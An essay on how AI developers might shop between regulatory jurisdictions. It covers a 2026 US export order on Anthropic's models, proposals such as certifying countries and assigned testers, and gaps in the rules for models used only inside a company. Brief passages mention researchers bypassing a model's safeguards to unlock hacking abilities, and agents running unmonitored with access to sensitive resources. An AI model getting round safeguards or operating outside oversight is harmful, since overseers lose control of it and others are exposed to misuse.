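Anthropic had more reason than most developers to consider leaving the United States. In February 2026 the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk after a dispute over military uses of its models. In early June it released Fable 5, which had safeguards against misuse, and Mythos 5, a version for vetted organisations that lacked some of those safeguards. A US company then warned senior officials that researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and could use the model's full hacking abilities.

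On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreigner access to either model. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the requirement covered foreigners everywhere, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic said it could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. It maintained that the flaws were minor and that other companies' models had them too.

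The Commerce Department regularly uses such "is informed" letters to restrict particular shipments, often of chip-making equipment to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) calls this letter's breadth unprecedented. The letter relied partly on a power to stop exports that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia, but it also covered users in Canada or Austria. It also treated using a model over the internet as an export. BIS had long held that remote access was not an export, which was why Chinese developers could rent Nvidia chips abroad.

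The House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to give BIS power over remote access, and Mayer Brown took this as a sign that BIS did not already have that power. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the department had exceeded its authority. No court had ruled by the time the order ended.

European politicians from several parties called for more independence from American AI, according to AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026). IAPP's *The Anthropic episode* argues that the order was probably not aimed at Europe. Export control was the tool the government had available, and it works by restricting foreigners. That explanation is more plausible than a deliberate attack on European customers, since the shutdown also affected Americans, including the National Security Agency, which was using Mythos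 5 and lost access.

The government began easing its restrictions on 26 June. In a second letter, it allowed about 100 organisations to use Mythos 5 again (Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models*, 2026) and exempted Anthropic's foreign employees. On the same day, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at the government's request, so it too faced pressure, though without a formal order.

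On 28 June Austria published a letter from its state secretary for digitalisation, Alexander Pröll, to the EU's technology commissioner. Pröll proposed exploring the "strategic establishment and participation" of Anthropic in the EU, and offered the company legal certainty, market access and capital. He did not explain how this would work and admitted that people would doubt it was possible, according to The Express Tribune's *Austria urges Europe to host Anthropic following US curbs on AI access* (2026). Anthropic did not immediately comment.

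Two days later Lutnick withdrew the order entirely. In a statement quoted by Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, he cited BIS's evaluation of the risk that the models would fall into the wrong hands. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Austria's offer probably had little influence on the withdrawal, because the US government had started to relax the order before the letter appeared.

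### Would a European Anthropic have been free?

If Anthropic had accepted Austria's invitation while the order was in force, the move would have made its problem worse. To run Fable 5 in Vienna, it would have had to send the model's weights there, which required a licence under the order. The order also covered re-exports, meaning transfers from one foreign country to another, so a customer in Berlin would have needed a licence too. Most of Anthropic's new Austrian staff would have been foreigners under US law.

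A move after 30 June would have been legally easier. BIS no longer required a licence for the two models, and its November rule formally removed a Biden-era export category for model weights. But the June letter shows that the department can impose a new requirement quickly, without publishing it or consulting anyone.

Redwood Research's *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US* argues that the president could stop a departure in several other ways, none of which would need a vote in Congress. Taking AI chips out of the country counts as an export even if the company keeps them. Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the president could freeze assets and block transactions with foreigners after declaring a threat from abroad. He could also press chip makers to stop supplying the company.

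Readers raised two objections in the LessWrong comments on *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US*. One was that model weights did not seem to be under export control, though the June order soon weakened this objection. The other was that a company could move its head office to Europe and keep using American data centres. It could, but the US government could cut off its access to them, so the company would still have to do what Washington wanted.

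The essay's argument about chips is stronger than its argument about emergency powers. The emergency law doesn't let the president block "informational materials", and courts have not settled whether that includes model weights. The Supreme Court has also ruled that the law does not authorise tariffs. Redwood replies that tariffs are taxes, while the law expressly allows the president to block transactions. A developer that tried to leave might eventually win in court, but its rivals would have released several new models by then.

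The November rule adds a smaller penalty for leaving the United States. A developer with an American parent can qualify for the exemption when it puts chips in Malaysia or Brazil. If Anthropic moved its parent company to Austria, it would lose that exemption.

### What holds a developer in place

The need for computing power is the strongest tie keeping a frontier developer where it is. According to Leicht's *Can You Poach A Frontier Lab?*, in early 2026 Anthropic had about a million of Amazon's Trainium2 chips coming online at a single 2.2-gigawatt project, while the EU's public supercomputers had about 57,000 AI chips in total. The ratio of almost 18 to one is only a rough guide, because the chips differ in power. Europe's planned "AI gigafactories" would not open before 2028, and a 1-gigawatt project in France had only a preliminary agreement.

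The need for electricity makes training hard to move. A developer with enough money can order more chips, but a 2.2-gigawatt site needs the output of about two large nuclear reactors and takes years to connect to the grid.

Capital also keeps developers in the United States. Leicht argued that Anthropic would not risk its planned share offering by moving to a smaller European stock exchange, and Anthropic went public as an American company in November. Government contracts give less reason to stay to a company that the Pentagon has already shut out, though it could lose other federal customers by leaving. Staff are easier to move abroad than power stations, but Redwood doubts that their knowledge would be enough to compete without the weights and the chips.

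By a rough calculation, moving could cost a developer more than it saved. An 18-day shutdown like June's would cost $900 million if the developer lost $50 million a day. With a 20 percent chance of another one each year, the expected loss is $180 million a year. If moving left the developer short of chips and cost it just 5 percent of $20 billion in annual revenue, it would lose $1 billion a year. Moving would save the $180 million only if it put the company beyond the US government's reach.

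| What the developer moves | What it takes | What changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership of the model | Contracts between subsidiaries | Some taxes | Duties that follow sales |
| A training run | Rented chips in another country | The copyright law that governs the copying | The EU's AI Act; US controls on the chips |
| The European head office | An office with real decision-makers | The lead privacy authority | The GDPR itself |
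| The worldwide head office | Investors, staff and the home government's consent in practice | Company law, some taxes and any rule that looks at headquarters | Rules of every market where it sells; US controls on American chips |
| The data centres | Years of construction, a power supply and often US licences | Local planning and energy law | US controls on American chips |

A developer could also leave gradually, by putting more of each year's new data centres and staff abroad while keeping its head office in the United States. Redwood expects even this to provoke the US government. Leicht thinks it could work if allied countries presented it as investment in American companies and let Washington limit what could move. They disagree mainly about politics, since both essays accept that the government has the legal tools to object. The November rule partly supports Leicht's view, because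 it lets American companies put chips in five foreign countries more easily than other companies can.

Governments could also compete for gradual expansion by weakening their rules. Leicht suggests that allied countries offer developers tax breaks, quick permits for data centres, and exemptions from copyright and data protection law that let them train as freely as in America. A developer could benefit without threatening to leave the United States, by asking several governments for terms before deciding where to build its next data centre, as car makers have long done with factories. Within the EU, though, a country such as Austria could offer money and permits but could not grant its own exemption from the GDPR or the AI Act.

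## Which rule designs limit forum shopping

Rule design can limit forum shopping even while some countries stay lax. For example, if the most important rules apply wherever a developer sells its products, a government that weakens its own AI rules to attract a data centre has little to offer the developer. A developer can choose where to put its head office and training, who supervises it, who certifies or tests its models, which voluntary frameworks it signs, and whether it releases a model at all. Each design in the table restricts one or two of these choices.

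| Design | What it blocks | Main way round it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger based on market access | Escape by moving the head office or the training | Leave the market, or use the model only in-house | Small markets may lose products |
| One central supervisor | Choice of supervisor | Lobby that supervisor | One mistake affects everyone |
| Lead authority that others can override | Most of the gain from a lenient supervisor | Benefit from delay before the first draft decision | Slow disputes between authorities |
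| Common floor with a top-up right | Gain from a country below the floor | Win an exemption through a powerful government | Hard negotiations and trade disputes |
| Recognition after a duty-by-duty test | Use of a lighter regime or a signature as a substitute | Rely on rules that match on paper but not in enforcement | Expert staff and repeated reviews |
| Disclosure of every test and refusal | Concealment of an unfavourable tester | Sound out testers informally, or test less | Weaker reasons to test voluntarily |
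| Assigned testers, paid from a pool | Choice of tester | Give the tester little time or access | More qualified testers than now exist |

### Rules that follow the market

A market trigger, which the EU and China already use, removes most of the gain from moving headquarters or training elsewhere. Lancieri and colleagues describe what can follow as a game in stages, in which a government makes a rule, companies comply or evade it, and the government decides whether to pursue the evaders. Companies that still find the rule too burdensome can leave the market, as Google did in China over censorship. If the government lacks the staff or the will to pursue evaders, companies that comply have to compete with them.

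Völkerrechtsblog's *When AI Rules Diverge* warns that companies can operate from a permissive country and serve a strict one through intermediaries. The EU limits this for models that developers have excluded from its market. Any company that builds such a model into a product and sells it in the EU takes on the model provider's duties, though it may know little about how the developer trained the model.

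A small country that uses a market trigger may lose access to the product. Several small countries can reduce that risk by setting the same conditions for access to all their markets.

### Certifying countries instead of companies

The most detailed plan of this kind comes from Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*. Its 12 authors include two Microsoft employees, writing in a personal capacity. They propose an International AI Organization that would certify countries, not companies, in roughly this way:

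1. Member countries agree on minimum standards for developing and using advanced AI.
2. The organisation checks whether each country has put the standards into law and can enforce them.
3. Members ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries.
4. Members can also refuse to export AI chips and other inputs to those countries.
5. In a stronger version, a country must adopt these trade restrictions itself to be certified.

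National regulators would still supervise the companies, but a small country without enough experts could ask the organisation to monitor its companies. One possible standard would require licences for models trained with more than 10²⁴ operations, for the firms that train them, and for data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. DeepSeek's V3, trained with roughly 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, would have needed a licence.

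Suppose a developer makes $2 billion a year in profit, $1.96 billion of it from five certified members and $40 million from a non-member, country N. Training in N, which has no licensing, would save it $150 million a year. Without trade restrictions, the developer moves its training there, keeps its customers and gains the $150 million. If all five members respond by banning its products, it loses $1.96 billion. A partial ban also makes the move unprofitable if the countries enforcing it account for more than 7.5 percent of the developer's profit.

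The ban also affects N's other exporters. A carmaker that designs its cars with a local model could no longer sell them to the members, so it would have a reason to press N's government to join. A careful AI developer in N would also lose its customers abroad, even if its models were safe, because the certificate belongs to the country. It could respond by moving its training to a member country, which would be forum shopping toward stricter rules.

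Enforcement would be difficult because customs officers inspecting a car cannot tell which AI model designed it. A developer in N could also avoid the import ban by selling nothing abroad and using its models to trade on financial markets. Only the restriction on chip exports would then affect it.

The global minimum tax follows a similar logic. The closest AI equivalent of its top-up tax would let an importing country demand access to a model, run a missing safety test itself and refuse the model until the developer cooperates. Trager and colleagues would similarly let leading states monitor foreign firms as a condition of trade, but they warn that this would be controversial and could make the common certificate less valuable.

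Requiring members to enforce the ban helps with a common weakness of international agreements, which is that each country would normally rather leave others to punish rule-breakers. A country that failed to punish them would lose its own certificate. But Trager and colleagues admit that if a few important markets left, others could follow. If the largest member left, the rest would have to ban its AI products, and many would probably rather soften the rule, as other countries did for the United States with the minimum tax.

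Supporters of the plan can cite precedents in money laundering and civil aviation, though the figures don't isolate the effect of country-level checks. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering, found 76 percent of countries compliant with its recommendations in 2022, up from 36 percent in 2012, but a country can comply while criminals go on laundering money. Civil aviation had 41 accidents in 1944 and 23 in 2019, even though passenger numbers grew many thousandfold, but aircraft also improved greatly over those 75 years.

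The trade restrictions would also need to survive a challenge at the World Trade Organization. Its "necessity test" weighs the importance of the goal, how far the measure serves it, how much the measure restricts trade, and whether a milder alternative exists. Trager and colleagues expect restrictions that follow an international standard to pass if they are effective. It may be hard to make them effective if nobody can tell which goods contain uncertified AI.

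### One supervisor, or several with a say

A rule that applies when a developer enters a market does not determine which authority will supervise that developer. Supervision by the EU's AI Office removes the choice of supervisor, while the European Data Protection Board lets other authorities overrule a lenient one.

Central supervision is faster and gives companies one set of answers, but it also gives them one target for lobbying. Lancieri and colleagues say that the French developer Mistral partly succeeded in pushing EU regulation toward private interests, and that technology companies have done the same in the United States. R Street, a free-market think tank in Washington, warns that AI safety rules in general risk capture, in which industry steers the rules to its own advantage. An override makes capture less useful, because if a company wins over the lead authority, the others may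 still overrule it. But an override cannot make a slow authority produce a draft, so the EU has added deadlines.

A single global supervisor would remove developers' choice of jurisdiction. Some proposals would model one on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites and can refer violations to the UN Security Council. Trager and colleagues think this approach is too political and too slow for AI. Governments with leading developers would also resist foreign inspectors who might pass trade secrets to rivals. Under Trager and colleagues' own plan, the national regulator acts as a firewall, but this means trusting each government to supervise companies it may want to protect.

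### Comparing regimes duty by duty

Recognizing compliance with another regime allows forum shopping if that regime is less strict, or if merely signing up to it counts as compliance. SB 53's clause on incident reports avoids both problems by requiring that the other standard be equivalent and that the developer actually comply with it.

The comparison has to go duty by duty because laws that look alike can differ in important details. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, describe several differences between California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which copies much of its text:

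| Duty | California | New York | Where could compliance with the other law count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report a critical safety incident | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | In California only |
| Protect whistleblowers | Yes | No equivalent | Nowhere |
| File a disclosure statement with the state | No | Yes, renewed every two years | Nowhere |
| Summarise risks from internal use | Every quarter | Every quarter | In both |

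The two laws would probably pass a test of overall equivalence, since they share most of their structure. If California then accepted compliance with New York's law in full, employees would lose the protection that California's law gives them. If New York accepted compliance with California's, it would hear about some incidents 12 days later than under its own law.

Authorities can enforce the same rule very differently, as the two supervisors of US state banks did, so matching texts are not enough. In aviation, the US Federal Aviation Administration assesses whether another country's authorities can hold airlines to international safety standards, without assessing each airline. An AI regulator could likewise check how many qualified staff a foreign regulator has and when it last penalised anyone. It would have to repeat the assessment whenever either country changed its law, and a small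 state might not have the staff to do so. Companies that want quick recognition will object to the delay, with some justification if the differences turn out to be trivial.

### Disclosing tests and refusals

A developer's choice of tester is harder to police because outsiders often don't know it made one. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) warns of "opinion shopping", the accountants' term for seeking an auditor likely to give a favourable view, and says AI auditing lacks safeguards strong enough to prevent it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers and outside evaluators usually negotiate individual, confidential contracts. Sometimes the public doesn't learn who the evaluator was.

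Brundage and colleagues propose standard contract terms that guarantee auditors a minimum of access and independence. They also suggest a public tracker that would show each company's safety policies, the rules that apply to it, its lead auditor and recent conclusions, so readers could notice when a company changed auditors. The tracker as they describe it would not list testers the company had turned away, so it would not have shown on its own that UK AISI did not have access to Mythos 5.1.

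Disclosing refusals would be valuable because a refusal is itself evidence. Suppose 20 percent of new models have a serious flaw. Developers that suspect a flaw refuse an outside test half the time, and other developers refuse 10 percent of the time for innocent reasons such as a tight schedule. If the first group is exactly the developers with flawed models, the chance that a refused model has a serious flaw is:

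(0.2 × 0.5) ÷ (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.1) ≈ 56 percent

Customers and regulators would therefore be right to treat a refusal as a warning, though not as proof. Financial auditors do something similar when a client withholds evidence without good reason, and Brundage and colleagues want AI auditors to do the same.

A developer could evade the disclosure duty by informally asking testers what they would look for before making a formal request, or by no longer inviting outside testers. Because companies that test less have less to disclose, the duty might punish careful developers unless the law also required a minimum of testing. The FDA's old proposal to make sponsors disclose earlier ethics reviews had fewer problems of this kind, because every trial needed a review anyway. Publishing the details of an AI test may also help developers pass it or help attackers find a weakness, so a public register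 should list only who tested what and when, and the full report should go to a regulator.

### Who picks the tester, and who pays

Disclosure makes shopping visible. A rule can also take the choice of tester away from the developer. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) recommends that a regulator or accreditation body choose the auditor, or that a central fund pay for the audit. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) lists measures for general-purpose AI that include early access for auditors the developer did not select. The EU now assigns certifiers for some high-risk systems, though the provider still pays.

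*Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations* (2024) compared who did the audits, and under what conditions, in nine US regimes for high-risk activities. It found that how far public bodies took part depended on how important the activity was and how concentrated the market was. For AI, it suggests combining a public body with private firms, each appointed from a pool according to its expertise. The study did not measure whether the audits worked.

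Assigning the tester does not settle who pays for the testing. Brundage and colleagues list several alternatives to payment by the developer, including a fund run by a regulator, an industry levy, and payment by insurers or business customers. They do not yet recommend any of these because there is little evidence on how well they work. A levy would not have to be large, since 0.1 percent of $100 billion in combined revenue would raise $100 million a year, more than the £66 million that UK AISI reports as its annual funding.

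Insurers have a financial reason to assess risks accurately, which makes them attractive as funders. But that reason covers only the losses they may have to pay for. If a policy pays out at most $500 million, the insurer has no financial reason to distinguish a $1 billion disaster from a $100 billion one.

The most immediate obstacle to having an authority assign testers is the shortage of them. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that only a few hundred people worked full time on outside safety assessment of frontier AI. Many other experts own shares in the companies they would have to examine. With so few candidates, an authority might have to assign the same organisation that the developer would have chosen. The developer could also limit what the tester learns by offering a slow connection, a few days of access or a version of the model with its safeguards on. Rules that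 assign testers therefore need to set minimum terms for access and time.

### Models just below the threshold

All of these designs depend on the law covering the developer or the model. Laws now usually decide coverage by compute thresholds, which measure the computation used to train a model rather than its capabilities. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) points out that no research finding marks 10²⁶ operations as the level at which models become dangerous. Lawmakers chose that number as a rough way to capture the next generation of models.

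The approximation became worse in September 2024, when OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. Such a model performs better with more computing power while answering, none of which counts toward a training threshold. The smaller o1-mini outperformed many frontier models at mathematics and coding, but its training almost certainly used fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Hundreds of small models working together could also be more dangerous than one large model, although each would be below the threshold.

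Developers can also dispute what belongs in the total. Consider a training run with these parts:

| Part of the work | Operations |
|---|---|
| Initial training on text | 8.0 × 10²⁵ |
| Later reinforcement learning | 1.5 × 10²⁵ |
| Use of another model to generate training data | 1.0 × 10²⁵ |
| Total | 10.5 × 10²⁵ |

The model exceeds 10²⁶ only if the generated data are included. Ball and Ramakrishnan raise similar questions about failed runs, models that keep learning after release, and models designed by another AI. Two states with the same threshold could answer these questions differently, so one state's law could cover a model that the other's doesn't. A developer that wanted to avoid regulation would then have a reason to plan its training around the more lenient definition.

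Brundage and colleagues note that thresholds based on measures such as computing power and revenue are easier to administer and more predictable for companies than judgements about capabilities. They recommend that regulators be able to change the threshold, and perhaps quickly exempt harmless cases. A fixed compute threshold eventually covers many ordinary companies as chips become cheaper.

A revenue threshold protects those companies but can exempt a dangerous one. A company that raised $3 billion from investors, trained a frontier model and sold nothing would escape SB 53's fuller duties. So would a young company in its first year of very fast growth, because the law uses the previous year's revenue.

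### Models that never leave the company

A company without products is an extreme case, but established developers also keep some models internal. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report described an internal "Model 2" that seemed more powerful than Mythos 5. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company used it heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data, and did not plan to release it. Anthropic said it routinely trains exploratory models it doesn't intend to release. The risk report also covered an instance of unmonitored, unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources, according to the contents listed in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*.

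Keeping frontier models for internal use may soon become a general policy. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on accounts from more than two dozen people familiar with discussions at the two companies. Both had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and many employees no longer believed the stronger models could be released safely. Staff were debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use, and whether to train new ones at all. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might slow down or hold back.

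The employees' stated concern was safety, not regulation, so this is not evidence of forum shopping. But keeping a model internal would take it outside most rules that apply on release. It would also make the company's location matter again, because a market trigger relies on customers staying where they are, and a model without customers is tied only to the places where the company trains and uses it.

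Kwon and Casper identify three gaps in how the EU rules, SB 53, the RAISE Act and a proposed federal law treat models that developers use internally. The first concerns scope. On their reading, which relies partly on the AI Act's preamble, the Act covers a model once the developer builds it into a system that it puts into service for its own use in the EU. The argument would not cover a system that only staff in San Francisco used. The two state laws mention internal use and require developers to review their risk assessments before using a model "extensively" inside the company, but they do not define "extensively". The federal bill, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, prohibits deployment without compliance only when the deployment is "outside the custody of the developer".

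The second gap arises because internal models change continuously. A regulator can examine each version of a product, but an internal system may receive new data, tools and permissions every day. If it improved by 1 percent a day on some measure, it would be almost two and a half times as good after 90 days, though no single change would look important. Both the EU Code and the state laws largely let the developer decide which changes are big enough to report.

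The third gap is a lack of information. Customers, journalists and outside researchers notice what a public model does, but only the company sees an internal one. The federal bill would let officials request a model's code, data and weights, but they would first need to know that the model existed. California and New York receive regular summaries of the risks from internal use, but not the test results behind them. The EU Code requires a detailed report only when a developer places a model on the market.

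Kwon and Casper describe several remedies without recommending one. A law could apply once a company relies on a model for important work or gives it access to sensitive systems. This rule would track the risk well, but a regulator would depend on the company to disclose how it uses the model. A threshold based on the total computing power used to run a model would be easier to verify, but could cover a harmless system and miss a dangerous one. Officials could also require permanent logs, inspect them and demand the underlying test results, provided they could protect trade secrets. Nuclear and banking supervisors already do this. Every remedy also depends on someone discovering violations, so whistleblower protection matters more for models used internally than for public products.

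Trager and colleagues' import rule could cover some internal use, since it applies to goods made with AI as well as to AI products. If a company used a secret model to design a drug and sold the drug abroad, the importing country could ask the company how it made the drug. That helps only if the company answers honestly or an employee speaks up.

### Regulating the company instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan would avoid many of these problems by regulating the large companies that develop frontier AI. Their example threshold covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on research and development of general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The duties would cover the company's activities as a whole, including models it has not released.

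They compare AI developers with banks. A drug doesn't normally become more dangerous after it leaves the factory, so it makes sense to approve each drug. But a bank's products can become dangerous overnight if the bank manages its risks badly, so supervisors examine the bank itself. Similarly, a developer could let a foreign spy steal an important algorithm or quietly abolish an internal safety check without changing any of its models, so a rule about models would not cover either event.

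The approach also removes the need to decide what counts as a new model. The company could report at regular intervals on dangerous abilities it had found in any of its systems, and immediately if it made a decision likely to increase them sharply, whether it called the result a new model, an update or a research prototype. Ball and Ramakrishnan leave open how strict the duties should be, from transparency alone to inspections like those at nuclear plants.

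One objection is that a company could split into several smaller ones, each below $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already treat commonly controlled companies as one in banking, labour and bankruptcy law. A split would also be easy to notice, since only a handful of companies can afford frontier research. This reply is convincing for subsidiaries, but less so for a genuine partnership in which a developer, a cloud company and an outside laboratory share the work.

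Ball and Ramakrishnan take more seriously the danger that smaller companies will acquire hazardous abilities. DeepSeek's final V3 training run used 2.79 million chip-hours, which would cost about $5.6 million at an assumed $2 an hour. Its total research spending was higher, but a company can build a strong model for far less than $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan respond that the largest developers will still pose special risks and need special supervision. They have no good answer for the many dangerous systems that might exist behind the frontier, except to invest heavily in making society more resilient.

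A spending trigger determines which companies a law covers, but not which country may regulate them. If each government regulated only the developers headquartered on its territory, developers could again choose their regulator by choosing where to put their head office. A company-based rule therefore works against forum shopping only if it also applies to foreign companies that sell in the country. Even then, it may not cover a foreign developer that sells nothing there. SB 53 is already a partial compromise, since it combines a compute threshold with duties that cover some of the company's internal conduct. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider such a mixture a sensible intermediate step.

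### What it costs to remove the choice

Rules that prevent forum shopping also keep developers from escaping bad rules. *AI regulation* (Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold, 2025) argues that competition over AI forces governments and companies to trade off two risks. Companies can exploit differences between countries' rules if governments tolerate them (arbitrage), but may have to build separate products or abandon some markets if each country insists on applying its own rules to everyone (fragmentation).

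Fragmented regulation takes a larger share of revenue from small developers than from large ones. If each additional regime costs a developer $5 million a year, ten regimes cost $50 million. That is 0.25 percent of revenue for a company with $20 billion in sales, but half the revenue of one with $100 million. A rule that stops large developers from forum shopping can therefore also protect them from smaller competitors, unless it exempts small companies or lets one report serve several regulators.

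Lancieri and colleagues call a moderate version "benign fragmentation", in which countries keep different rules and accept some arbitrage. They think it works if compliance is cheap and companies gain little from offering the same product everywhere. The second condition fits frontier AI poorly, because training a model costs much more than copying it. Countries can also harmonise their rules, as competition authorities did to some extent for merger reviews. That harmonisation took decades of cooperation and is now weakening as governments put national industries first.

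Having several regimes also leaves room to experiment, which matters while nobody knows whether audits, licences or liability will work best. *Regulatory Markets* (2026), a later version of Hadfield and Clark's proposal for competing private regulators, starts from the premise that governments in market economies have limited influence over industry.

Having several regulators also reduces the danger that one of them is wrong for everyone, but only if developers have to satisfy them all. Suppose each regulator has a 20 percent chance of missing a dangerous model and a 10 percent chance of wrongly blocking a harmless one, independently of the others:

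| Arrangement | A dangerous model gets through | A harmless model is stuck |
|---|---|---|
| One central regulator | 20% | 10% |
| Three regulators, and the developer must satisfy all | 0.8% | 27% |
| Three regulators, and the developer needs only one | 49% | 0.1% |

In the last row, a developer that can go elsewhere almost never loses a good product to one regulator's mistake, which is the best argument for forum shopping. The best argument against it is that a dangerous model is more than twice as likely to get through as it would be with a single regulator. Real regulators often use the same tests and so make the same mistakes, which reduces the differences between the three rows.

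How much choice to allow should therefore depend on how much harm a mistake would do. If a regulator wrongly blocks a writing assistant for a year, its users lose a convenience they could have had elsewhere, but if a regulator overlooks a model that can help someone make a biological weapon, people in every country may suffer. Trager and colleagues' plan allows for this difference by setting a common minimum where countries agree and letting smaller groups of countries add stricter rules. Lancieri and colleagues doubt that governments will agree on much worldwide. They expect countries to keep control of matters such as chips and training data, and to cooperate within blocs where a shared rule brings clear economic benefits.
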